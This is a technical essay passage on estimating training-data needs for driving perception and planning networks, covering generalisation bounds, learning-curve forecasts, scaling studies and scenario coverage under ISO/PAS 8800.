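PAC-Bayes bounds do depend on what training found. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a probability distribution *P* over the possible weights. Training then yields a distribution *Q*, and the bound charges for the distance between them. In the form that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

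average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/δ) + 2) / (2*n* − 1)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*. If *P* gives all *H* functions equal probability and *Q* puts all its probability on one, the divergence equals ln *H*, and the earlier problem returns. But if *P* gives more probability to networks with a short description, the divergence is small when *Q* puts all its probability on a network that fits into a small file.

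Lotfi and colleagues shrank the file by letting training move the weights only within a random low-dimensional slice of the full weight space, rounding the results to a few learned values, and compressing what was left. Their best ImageNet network took 46.3 kilobytes. This reduces the file-size term in the simple bound from 555 million, for the 25-million-weight network, to about 257,000. The number of images needed for one percentage point drops from 2.8 trillion to 1.3 billion, which is still about a thousand times the size of ImageNet. Unlike VC dimension, however, this approach distinguishes networks trained on real labels from networks that fit shuffled ones. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the networks that fitted them no longer compressed, and the bound rose to 100 percent.

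It is less clear whether compression explains why networks generalise. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the terms of these bounds separately on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, and the bound followed the large training error of the compressed network. A flat term does little to show how the difficulty of a task changes the amount of data it needs.

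The intrinsic dimension of the data offers another way out. A handful of settings fixes most of what SMIRK's images show: which figure, how far away, at what angle, moving how fast. Suppose the target function changes only gradually with these settings, and that a training example within a tenth of the range on each setting is close enough. Four settings then take about 10⁴ examples and ten settings take 10¹⁰. So the requirement depends on how many ways a scene can vary, and the pixel count drops out. The trouble is that a real street varies in far more than ten ways, and some of the changes are abrupt, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. (Lotfi and colleagues also speak of intrinsic dimension, but they mean the number of directions in which the weights have to move.)

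### The best bounds so far

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first error bound below 100 percent for a network of practical size, and described its bounds as "far from tight". Lotfi and colleagues listed that bound as 96.5 percent and lowered it to 93.5 percent. The much lower bounds reported since then depend on images kept out of training.

| Work and dataset | Test error | Guaranteed upper limit | Evidence behind the limit |
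|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 58.2% | training images |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | held-out images |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | held-out images |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ImageNet | – | 93.5% | training images |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ImageNet | – | 40.9% | held-out images |
| Göring and colleagues, ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% | held-out images |

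Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound a network's error by comparing it with a second network. They train the second network on a random part of the data, test it on the rest, and then measure how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled images. The first network's true error can't exceed the second's error plus the rate of disagreement. For comparison, they also computed an older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, for a CIFAR-10 network and got 3.8 × 10²¹ percent.

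Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar chain in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They give each held-out image the label of its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer, then add up three rates: how often this label is wrong, how often it differs from the network's answer, and how often a network trained without those images differs from the final one. Their ImageNet figure, based on about 10,000 held-out images, covers only the simpler nearest-neighbour rule on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained network.

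Lotfi and colleagues obtain their 40.9 percent bound by training on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. They acknowledge that this is only a variant of the Hoeffding bound on a validation set.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report a much stronger limit, computable from training data alone: 30 percent error for an ImageNet network with a validation error of 20 percent. This is hard to believe because, apart from the training error, their formula uses only constants and the way the training examples spread over regions of the input space. If the regions were drawn from the images alone, the network that fitted 95.20 percent of random ImageNet labels would get a limit of about 35 percent or less, although its true error is 99.9 percent. Bazinet and colleagues computed this type of bound for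 CIFAR-10 and got 90.58 percent, about the error rate of random guessing.

All these results concern classification of whole images, which is easier to analyse than drawing boxes around pedestrians. A team can use them to certify a network it has already trained, but not to decide how many images to order beforehand. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, come closer to a tool for use during development. They train on growing portions of the data, add up how badly each network predicts the next portion's labels, and subtract the final network's loss on all the labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the result tracked the generalisation gap with correlations above 0.9. The method needs no held-out data, but it too applies to a dataset the team already has.

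### Ten examples per weight

A popular rule of thumb is to have ten training examples per weight. By that rule, SMIRK's detector would need 75 million images, but it had about 110,000. The small Inception network on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 weights and would need 16 million images, but it reached 89 percent accuracy with 50,000, using random cropping to add variety. ResNet-50 has over 20 million weights, and Göring and colleagues trained it from scratch to an error of 4.3 percent on the same 50,000 images, or about one image for every 400 weights.

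The number of weights predicts accuracy poorly even for networks of similar size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a fully connected network with 1,735,178 weights reached only about 53 percent accuracy on the same images. Inception's convolutional design, which detects the same pattern anywhere in the picture, improved accuracy far more than any adjustment of the ratio.

The rule does have a basis in linear models. Suppose a linear model with 100 weights is fitted by least squares to *n* examples with random normal inputs and noisy labels. If many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, the smallest is used. The noise then adds an expected error of 100/(*n* − 101) times the noise variance when *n* is above 101, and *n*/(99 − *n*) times the noise variance when *n* is below 99.

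| Examples | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Ten examples per weight bring the added error down to 11 percent of the noise, which is a reasonable place to stop. But the table also shows a problem around 100 examples that the rule leaves out. There the model can only just fit every label, and fitting the noise in the labels distorts it. With fewer examples, a less distorted fit is possible, though the model then also misses part of the signal, an error the table doesn't include. Going from 50 examples to 110 can therefore make the model worse.

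The same peak appears when the data stay fixed and the model grows. Test error falls, rises near the size at which the network just fits the training labels, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Göring and colleagues saw it in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using networks up to 32 times the base width and wrong labels for up to 20 percent of the images. In their analysis, the last hidden layer improved steadily with width, and the peak came from the final layer, which takes the hidden layer's output as its input. Modern image networks are usually well past the peak and normally have more weights than training examples. A developer whose network only just fits its training labels should be more careful, because buying a modest amount of extra data could improve the network less than expected for this reason alone.

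### Independent draws from one distribution

Every bound so far assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the examples in operation come from the same distribution. Driving data violate both assumptions.

Consecutive video frames are not independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would estimate an average equally well. For *n* frames in clips of *m* frames each, with a correlation ρ between frames of the same clip, it is

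*n*(eff) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

SMIRK's recordings average about 100 frames per scenario, so 110,000 frames come from roughly 1,100 scenarios. If the detector's errors within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, dividing the frame count by 50.5 gives the equivalent of about 2,200 independent images. At a correlation of 0.9 the equivalent is about 1,200, and at 0.1 about 10,000. The same correction applies to a test set. At a correlation of 0.5, matching the 18,444 independent images from the simple bound would take about 930,000 frames from 9,300 clips. Recording at twenty frames a second instead of ten would double the storage and add almost no information.

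The formula is exact for averages, such as a measured error rate. It is only a guide for training, because neighbouring frames show the network slightly different poses and positions. The sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. SMIRK's training and validation images contain three human figures, so the sample size for estimating how well the detector works on a new person is closer to three.

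A new city breaks the other half of the assumption, that training images and operational images come from the same distribution. Suppose a tenth of the images in operation show street furniture, clothing or vehicles that the training data lack. If the detector errs on 1 percent of familiar images and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones, its overall error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 percent. More images from the old city can lower the error on familiar images but may not reduce the error on unfamiliar ones. The day-only detector of Hashemi and colleagues faced a similar shift on night images from the same dataset.

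Frames can also be grouped by city instead of by clip. Suppose a dataset has a million frames, 200,000 from each of five cities, and errors within a city have a correlation ρ of only 0.01. The effective sample size for performance across cities is then about 500. More driving in the same five cities cannot raise it above 500, because each city can contribute at most 1/ρ, or 100. Even this calculation assumes that the five cities are a random sample of all those where the system will operate, but developers tend to start where the weather is good and permits are easy to get.

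## Estimating the amount from learning curves

Statistical bounds are little help in deciding how many images to order, so developers usually estimate the number by experiment. They train the network on small portions of the data they already have, plot the score against the number of examples, and extend this learning curve until it reaches the target score. The estimate applies only to a target for the average score, and it becomes less reliable the further they extend the curve.

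### From a few training runs to an order

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw nested subsets of the available data, for example 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of the amount the team might eventually collect.
2. Train the same network in the same way on each subset and score every version on one fixed validation set.
3. Fit a curve with two or three adjustable constants to these points.
4. Solve the curve for the number of examples at which it reaches the target score.

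The usual curve is a power law, on which the error falls in proportion to the number of examples *n* raised to a fixed negative exponent:

error(*n*) = *a* · *n*^(−*b*)

Dividing the error by *k* takes *k*^(1/*b*) times as much data, where *b* is the exponent of the learning curve. If *b* is 0.3, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, times as much data. If *b* is 0.1, it takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much. A team that starts with 10,000 images would need about 100,000 in the first case and about 10 million in the second.

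In practice, error rarely falls to zero. Wrong labels, ambiguous images, or a network too small to express the target function can leave a floor that more data will not lower. A few small training runs may not reveal this floor. In the following made-up example, the error in percent is 40 · (*n*/1,000)^(−0.3) for one curve, which has no floor, and 5 + 35 · (*n*/1,000)^(−0.364) for the other, which has a floor of 5%.

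| | No floor | Floor at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Error with 1,000 images | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Error with 2,000 images | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Error with 4,000 images | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| Error with 8,000 images | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Images needed for 10% error | 102,000 | 210,000 |
| Images needed for 5% error | 1,024,000 | no amount is enough |

The curves never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points over the measured range, and retraining with another random seed could easily move a point by that much. Yet reaching 10 percent takes twice as many images according to one curve as according to the other, and their results for 5 percent are completely different.

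For video, the subsets should consist of whole clips. A random tenth of all frames would include frames from nearly every clip, so the team could not use the curve to estimate the value of new clips.

### Four curves on seven vision tasks

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas et al., 2022) develops this procedure into a method for vision tasks and tests it. Earlier researchers had mostly used power laws to predict a score from an amount of data. This paper estimates the amount needed to reach a given score, because mistakes in either direction are expensive. A team that orders too little data has to send its drivers out again, and a team that orders too much pays for unnecessary labelling. Outlining one object for segmentation takes 15 to 40 seconds, so labelling 100,000 driving images with ten cars each takes 170 to 460 days of nonstop work.

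They compared four curves for the score, each with three constants *p*, *q* and *r* to fit:

- power law: *p* · *n*^*q* + *r*
- logarithmic: *p* · log(*n* + *q*) + *r*
- arctangent: (200/π) · arctan(*p* · π*n*/2 + *q*) + *r*
- algebraic root: 100*n* / (1 + |*pn*|^*q*)^(1/*q*) + *r*

All seven tasks involved perception. Three were image classification, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A fourth was finding objects in the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC. The other three came from driving: labelling every pixel of BDD100K images, and two tasks on nuScenes, a public dataset of street scenes, which were finding objects in three dimensions and drawing a map of the surroundings from above.

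On ImageNet, the network needed about 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues fitted the curves to runs with up to 600,000 images. The predicted accuracies at 900,000 images were off by only 1 to 6 percent, but the predictions of how many images the network needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

A small error in the predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated amount of data because the learning curve is nearly flat for large datasets. Suppose the error rate follows a power law with exponent *b* = 0.3 and is 33 percent with 900,000 images. From there, reaching 32 percent takes 97,000 more images, and reaching 30 percent takes 337,000 more. A curve that is off by one percentage point therefore misestimates the amount by roughly 100,000 images. In general, converting a small relative mistake in the error rate into data multiplies it by about 1/*b*, so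 forecasts are less accurate when the curve is flatter.

For the same reason, the curve that predicts scores best may be a poor choice for deciding how much data to collect. When Mahmood and colleagues fitted curves using only a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent had by far the lowest error in predicted accuracy, 3.2 points compared with 23.9 for the power law. But the arctangent levels off at a ceiling, and if the fitted ceiling lies just above the target, the curve reaches the target only with a very large amount of data. For the 67 percent target, it gave an estimate of about 4.5 million images, five times the number actually needed.

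### Why five rounds beat one

Mahmood and colleagues simulated a team that starts with a tenth of a dataset (a fifth for VOC) and may collect more data in one, three or five rounds. After each round, the team refits the learning curve with the new score included and estimates how much data to collect next.

They also added a correction factor, which raises the target slightly before the team solves for the amount of data. They set it by running the simulation on CIFAR-10, where they already knew the full curve, and finding the smallest increase that would have made every estimate large enough to reach its target. They then used that increase on the other datasets.

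The table shows the ratio of data collected to data needed when the team uses the power law. Each entry is the lowest ratio across all the target scores tested, so a value below 1 means the team missed at least one target.

| Task | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
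| VOC detection | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| nuScenes detection | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.09 |
| BDD100K segmentation | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes map | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

With one round, the power law's estimate was about half of what the hardest target required on every task except VOC. More rounds help because, after an order that is too small, the team can measure performance at a larger dataset size and extrapolate less far in the next fit. An order that is too large can't be corrected, since the team has already paid for the images. Mahmood and colleagues therefore recommend starting with one of the curves that tend to underestimate, adding the correction, and planning up to five rounds.

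The correction is risky when a team collects data in a single round. On the nuScenes map task, it replaced a data order that was too small with one at least 25 times too large. A margin that suits small photographs of animals and vehicles may not suit street scenes, so a team would do better to set the margin using an earlier driving dataset of its own.

When only one round remains, a team can fit many curves and use the smallest and largest estimates as lower and upper limits. For nuScenes detection, with eight curves fitted to a tenth of the data, the true amount fell between these limits 88 percent of the time. On average, however, the limits ran from about half the true amount to 31 times the true amount, which is too wide a range for setting a budget.

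To save computing in these simulations, Mahmood and colleagues read the score after each round from a line drawn through earlier measurements instead of training a new network. They also kept the network and the sampling method fixed, whereas a real team would probably change both over five rounds. Deliberately selecting examples can work better than the random sampling used for these curves.

### Pretrained networks need fewer labels, but how many fewer?

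Many teams start with a pretrained network and adjust its weights on their own labelled data. This can greatly reduce the number of labels they need, even if the gain in accuracy looks modest. If pretraining lowers the error by a fifth at every dataset size and the exponent stays at 0.3, the team needs 0.8^(1/0.3), or 48 percent, of the labels to reach the same error. However, if the learning curves with and without pretraining meet as the dataset grows, the saving disappears. A team can find out which case applies by measuring both curves.

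Pretraining also changes the shape of the curve. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues at Amazon studied pretrained networks, starting with as few as five labelled images per class. They found that the error falls slowly at first and follows a power law only later. A power law fitted to the slow part extrapolates that slow progress and can greatly overestimate the data needed, whereas Mahmood and colleagues' power laws mostly underestimated it.

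Jain and colleagues address this problem with a curve that, on logarithmic axes, is a parabola up to a switching point and a straight line after it. Five early measurements are not enough to locate the switching point reliably, so a second model predicts it from the learning curves of other datasets. They also limit each order to the largest number of images for which three standard deviations of the predicted score stay within 5 percentage points.

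Over ten detection datasets, the average error in predicted scores fell from 3.6 points with the power law to 2.4 with the two-piece curve. The effect on orders was larger. On KITTI, a set of German street scenes, using the power law led to ordering about six times the data needed, compared with 1.2 times for the two-piece curve with limited orders. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the ratio fell only from 1.6 to 1.4. The reported 91 percent average reduction in over-ordering for detection excludes the datasets on which the power law overshot more than tenfold. Results also varied a lot between random samples, and on KITTI the standard deviation of the power law's overshoot was larger than the overshoot itself.

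Jain and colleagues also repeated Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with a network trained from scratch. Their power law was off by 0.9 points, compared with 39 in the original test. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the subsets and training settings differed, but such a large gap suggests that training the small networks carefully matters at least as much as choosing the curve.

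They compared forecasting methods, and the errors of those methods cannot be converted into a number of labels saved by pretraining. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) studies pretraining itself but does not give that number either. It fits curves to small runs of networks that learn from unlabelled images, then predicts how useful the features from larger runs will be to a simple classifier. A curve based only on the amount of computing missed the accuracy by 0.0016 on driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo and by 0.0033 on nuPlan, a dataset for driving research, but by 0.0425 on ImageNet. A developer could use such a curve to plan the computing for pretraining, but would still have to measure how much labelled data is needed afterwards.

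### Perception with fifty million examples

The largest perception experiment comes from Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 25 to 483 million weights to locate road users in three dimensions from camera, radar and laser scanner data. They used up to about 50 million training examples, each from a different ten-second stretch of driving, out of 169,000 hours recorded in more than ten US cities.

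More data lowered the loss for every size of network, but the gains shrank, and the points did not follow the straight line on logarithmic axes that researchers often report for language models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because driving data are repetitive, even across separate stretches, and because most of the labels came from another network that makes mistakes. The labelling network had the advantage of using later frames as well as earlier ones, but a detector that copies its labels perfectly also copies its errors. If label errors flatten the curve, better labels would help more than additional driving data.

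The training recipe gives some idea of how pretraining changes the need for human labelling. After the 50 million automatically labelled examples, the network trained on 600,000 stretches that people had labelled, about one for every 80 in the first stage. It then trained on 798 stretches from Waymo's public dataset and achieved the best result so far on that dataset's benchmark. The detector clearly needed more human labelling than those 798 stretches, because it also relied on the 600,000 and on a labelling network trained on data that people had labelled.

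### Planning with thousands of hours of driving

More of the large experiments concern planning, in which a network decides where the car should go. Their results do not carry over directly to pedestrian detection. A planning network usually learns to imitate recorded drivers, so the path each driver took serves as the label and nobody has to draw boxes. The network may also take as input object positions that a perception system has already found.

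In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from a camera image, the car's speed and its next manoeuvre. They used ten nested datasets, each twice the size of the previous one, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and kept the training and test regions separate. The main measure was the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

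To test forecasting, they fitted curves to the runs with up to 2,048 hours and asked how many hours it would take to reach the accuracy that they had in fact reached with 8,192. These are the results for the smaller of two networks, built on ResNet-18:

| Manoeuvre | Error with 8,192 hours | Hours the curve predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 m | 4,793 |
| Lane keeping | 0.88 m | 4,931 |
| Lane change | 1.54 m | 10,000 |
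| Turning | 1.73 m | 2,789 |

The learning curve for turning was fitted to eight measurements and extrapolated only fourfold, yet it predicted only about a third of the hours needed. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours had lowered the overall error by just 2.4 centimetres.

Naumann and colleagues then fitted a curve to all ten points and extrapolated it. Lowering the error by a further 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 percent would take 29,000, and 5 percent would take 273,000. A 5 percent reduction is less than five centimetres. The curve levels off at 0.543 times the error at 16 hours. At 8,192 hours it reaches about 0.581 times that error, so if the curve holds, more data could lower the error by at most about 7 percent.

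But that floor applies only to the ResNet-18 version. A version with the larger ResNet-50 (31.5 million weights in total, compared with 18.4 million) reached the same overall error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less. For lane changes, it needed 78 percent less. A team that sees its curve flatten should try a larger network before it pays for more driving.

Those errors are open-loop measures, which compare predictions with recordings while the network has no control of the car. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, so its steering affects the situations it faces next. Naumann and colleagues ran such a test in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The distance between failures grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. They attribute this partly to the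 recordings, which mostly show cars in the middle of their lane and so give the network few examples of driving near the edge. The simulator's artificial images may also have contributed, though adding image variations in training did not remove the plateau.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) reports a better match between the two kinds of test. The loss followed a power law in the amount of computing, and the closed-loop results improved along with it. The study used 447,000 hours of driving, and its network predicts the movements of up to eight road users from positions, maps and traffic lights, without camera images. The absence of images may explain part of the contrast with Naumann and colleagues, since simulated positions look much like real ones.

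Baniodeh and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing computing budget between network size and data. The best network size grew with the budget to the power of 0.63, an exponent about one and a half times that for the best dataset size. With ten times the computing, the best network is therefore about four times as large and uses between two and three times the data. For the same budget, the best language model would be around 50 times larger than the best driving model. They suggest this may be because driving networks need more examples to capture uncommon behaviour.

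A network's gain from more data also depends on what it is trained to predict. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trained large planning networks on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames. Such networks usually learn only from the points on the driver's path, a handful of numbers per frame. The paper added a second task, predicting images, which gives the network far more to learn from each frame. For one design, increasing the data from 700,000 to 70 million frames lowered the average path error by 4 percent without the second task (1.54 to 1.48 metres) and by 34 percent with it (1.60 to 1.06 metres).

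They conclude that training on paths alone soon stops helping, but the results from their other design only partly support this. With paths alone, that design improved by 22 percent over the same range, and image prediction reduced its final error by only 4 percent. The test set had 100 scenarios, so small differences are weak evidence.

Li and colleagues also found that pretraining does not always help. At 700,000 frames, a planner built on DINOv3, a pretrained vision network with 7 billion weights, had an error of 2.14 metres, against 1.75 for a planner with 50 million weights. At 70 million frames, the DINOv3 planner was slightly more accurate but had a collision rate 14 percent higher. In a separate test, they pretrained planners on nuPlan and then adjusted them on a smaller set of difficult manoeuvres. This made the DINOv3 planner worse, apparently because it had adapted to the ordinary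 driving in nuPlan, while the planners that also predicted images improved.

### When the average improves and the dangerous case does not

Suppose one in a thousand pedestrians in a test set uses a wheelchair and the detector never recognises wheelchair users. If more data reduce the misses from 50 per thousand pedestrians to 25, the learning curve shows the average error halving, even if the detector still misses every wheelchair user.

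Mahmood and colleagues found a milder version in nuScenes when they drew a separate curve for each class of object. As the dataset grew, scores sometimes fell slightly for bicycles, trucks and construction vehicles, which also had the three lowest final scores. For most classes, the fitted curves predicted larger gains from additional data than actually occurred. Forecasts of the amount needed were worst for bicycles and construction vehicles. A team that cares about cyclists therefore needs a separate curve for them, though it will be noisier than the curve for the average across classes.

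In Naumann and colleagues' planning data, lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the driving, turns 5.2 percent and lane changes 3 percent. Adding two side cameras left the overall error about the same, but at 512 hours it improved turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 percent, which the average alone would not have shown.

Different measures of the same network can move in opposite directions. Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022) reported an early case from planning in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*. They trained a driving network in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and tested it in a town that was not in its training data.

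| | 100,000 images | 160,000 images | 220,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route completed | 91.0% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| Infraction score (higher is better) | 18 | 37 | 44 |
| Pedestrians hit per km | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Times stuck per km | 2.4 | 6.7 | 11.8 |

With more data, the car hit fewer people but got stuck more often. Whether 220,000 images are better than 100,000 therefore depends on the measure, and judged by route completion alone, more data would appear harmful. Klingner and colleagues combined the two main measures into one driving score, which rose from 16.8 to 32.2. The program that the network imitated scored only 46.8 and also got stuck regularly, so more training data from it would probably not improve the network much.

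The individual points were also unstable. During a single training run, the driving score on the test routes swung between about 5 and 35, depending on when Klingner and colleagues stopped training. Repeated tests of the same network had standard deviations of several score points, and three data points this unstable cannot support a forecast.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how more data changed the internal values of planning networks, which take vehicle positions and maps as input. The simulation results of the network trained to imitate drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal values where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later.

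In networks trained on more scenes, the internal values carried more information about nearby vehicles than about distant ones, which is sensible. But they did not distinguish a vehicle coming closer from one moving away. Before collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision. When Jeon and colleagues removed the other vehicles from the scenes, the networks drove worse, although driving should have been easier. More training data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The learning curve had therefore flattened even though the network had not learned all it needed about the vehicles around it.

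A learning curve also depends on the conditions in its test set. Naumann and colleagues kept the mix of conditions the same at every dataset size, with 84 percent of the driving by day, 9 percent at night and 5 percent on snow or ice. Their forecast of 273,000 hours applies if the additional driving has the same mix. It would be wrong for a team that planned to collect only night driving, or to sell the car in a country with long winters.

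Such a forecast can be far off. In the earlier example of a new city, the overall error was 3.9 percent, and unfamiliar images accounted for 3 percentage points of that. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as much data from the old city would halve the error on familiar images. If the error on unfamiliar images stayed the same, the overall error would fall only to 3.45 percent, while a curve measured in the old city would correctly show a drop from 1 to 0.5 percent there. To forecast the error in the new city, the team needs to measure every point on the curve with test images from that city.

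## Spread of scenarios: whether the data cover the conditions of driving

A learning curve holds only for the conditions in its test set, so a team also has to check which driving conditions its data contain, how often each occurs, and in what combinations.

### Coverage, representativeness and balance

A team can assess a dataset's representativeness and balance as well as its coverage. Coverage is the share of defined conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the dataset contains. A dataset is representative if conditions are about as frequent in it as they are in operation. It is balanced if it has a similar number of examples of each condition, however often that condition occurs in operation.

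Suppose 10 percent of the pedestrians a car encounters are out at night, and one in a thousand uses a wheelchair, whether by day or at night. A team can afford to label 1,000 pedestrians and considers three ways to choose them.

| | Share in operation | Representative | At least one of each | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, on foot | 89.91% | 899 | 898 | 250 |
| Night, on foot | 9.99% | 100 | 100 | 250 |
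| Day, wheelchair | 0.09% | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| Night, wheelchair | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 250 |
| Coverage, one example required | | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage, 100 examples required | | 50% | 51% | 100% |
| Share to replace to match operation | | 0.02% | 0.1% | 65% |

A single wheelchair user at night is enough for full coverage in the simplest sense, but a network will learn little from one example. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore let the team require *n* examples. Applied to this table, their formula is

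coverage(*n*) = (sum over all conditions of the smaller of *n* and the number of examples) / (*n* · number of conditions)

With *n* = 100, only the balanced dataset has full coverage, and it is by far the least representative. The team would have to label about a million pedestrians to get 100 wheelchair users at night without distorting the frequencies.

The best choice depends on what the data are for. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of people on foot by day, 5 percent at night and 40 percent of wheelchair users. It misses 1.4 percent of pedestrians in operation but 21.5 percent in the balanced set. The balanced set measures the miss rate for wheelchair users much better, but the team has to weight the results by how often each group occurs in operation to state an average.

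*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found the same conflict in real images. It selected test images for an object detector so that every combination of two labels appeared, then every combination of three, then of four. The selection resembled the training data less with each step.

### From missed stop signs to data requirements

The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published a worked example that starts with a safety requirement and ends with a dataset. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a network that finds and classifies traffic signs for an automated car on British roads. The title refers to a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The reasoning for stop signs goes like this:

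1. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins leaves the number open. If it were one, and the car passed 500 stop signs in that distance, it could miss at most 0.2 percent of them.
2. The camera records each sign many times as the car approaches. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also avoid false detections in more than 99 percent of frames and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
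3. Developers need a score they can compute during training, so these demands become an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The network must reach it in all listed conditions of weather, light and sign damage.
4. The required score and conditions determine what the data must contain.

The 95 percent requirement would allow a network to miss some signs entirely. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames a second, so the network may miss an average of about three frames per sign. But a network that misses every frame of one sign in twenty also detects signs in about 95 percent of frames, and it would fail to detect 25 of the 500 signs. To rule this out, the requirement would need a limit for each sign as well as an average.

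The allowance for false detections is also generous. One false stop sign per hundred frames means one every ten seconds, so later components have to filter them out, for example by comparing detections with a map. Using a single score also needs justification, because mAP measures how well boxes overlap in the image, not distances on the road. Hawkins asks developers to calculate real distances from the video and show that a network with a sufficient score also meets the 1.2-metre limit.

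The data requirements fall under four headings. The example's images, about 52,000 in 43 classes of sign, come from German roads.

| | Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images like those from the car's own camera, showing only signs used in the UK | Compare the two cameras, remove signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy | Boxes that enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it | Train the labelling staff, check random samples |
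| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, drop surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of the listed conditions | Add synthetic images where real ones are lacking |

Merging the wildlife warnings is reasonable if the car reacts to all of them the same way. The relevance check is weaker because German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left, and removing foreign signs does not correct that difference.

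Hawkins says that the verification data should not be balanced in the same way as the development data. Hawkins has people outside the development team assemble this separate set, with extra images of extreme conditions.

### What completeness asks for

The example lists six features. Rain and fog each have four levels, glare is absent or comes from one of three angles, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three levels each. The number of combinations is

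4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

For 43 classes of sign, this makes 74,304 combinations. Even if no two of the 52,000 images showed the same combination, 30 percent of the combinations would have no image. Hawkins also sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, so at least 44 percent of the combinations have no image in the development data.

Real images are spread much less evenly. If each of the six features independently took its most extreme value in one image out of 50, all six extremes would occur together in one image out of 15.6 billion.

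Hawkins requires only viable combinations, and the count depends heavily on which ones the team considers viable. Suppose the team takes glare to mean direct sunlight and rules it out in the dark and in the thickest fog. That leaves 1,080 combinations per sign and 46,440 in total, slightly fewer than the number of images. But headlights also cause glare at night, so this definition would exclude a real hazard along with the impossible cases.

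The team fills the remaining gaps, such as the shortage of heavy-rain images in the example, with synthetic images. Software uses simple mathematical formulas to add fog to existing photographs, and generative AI adds glare and rain. The original label remains valid because the sign has not moved, so one clear photograph can supply many combinations. The team inspects random samples of the generated images for relevance and accuracy.

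A synthetic image counts as covering a combination even if it looks little like a real photograph. In the verification tests, the chosen network kept its mAP of 0.90 until the artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5. The team would need at least some photographs of signs in real fog to know what this result means for real fog.

### Settling for pairs

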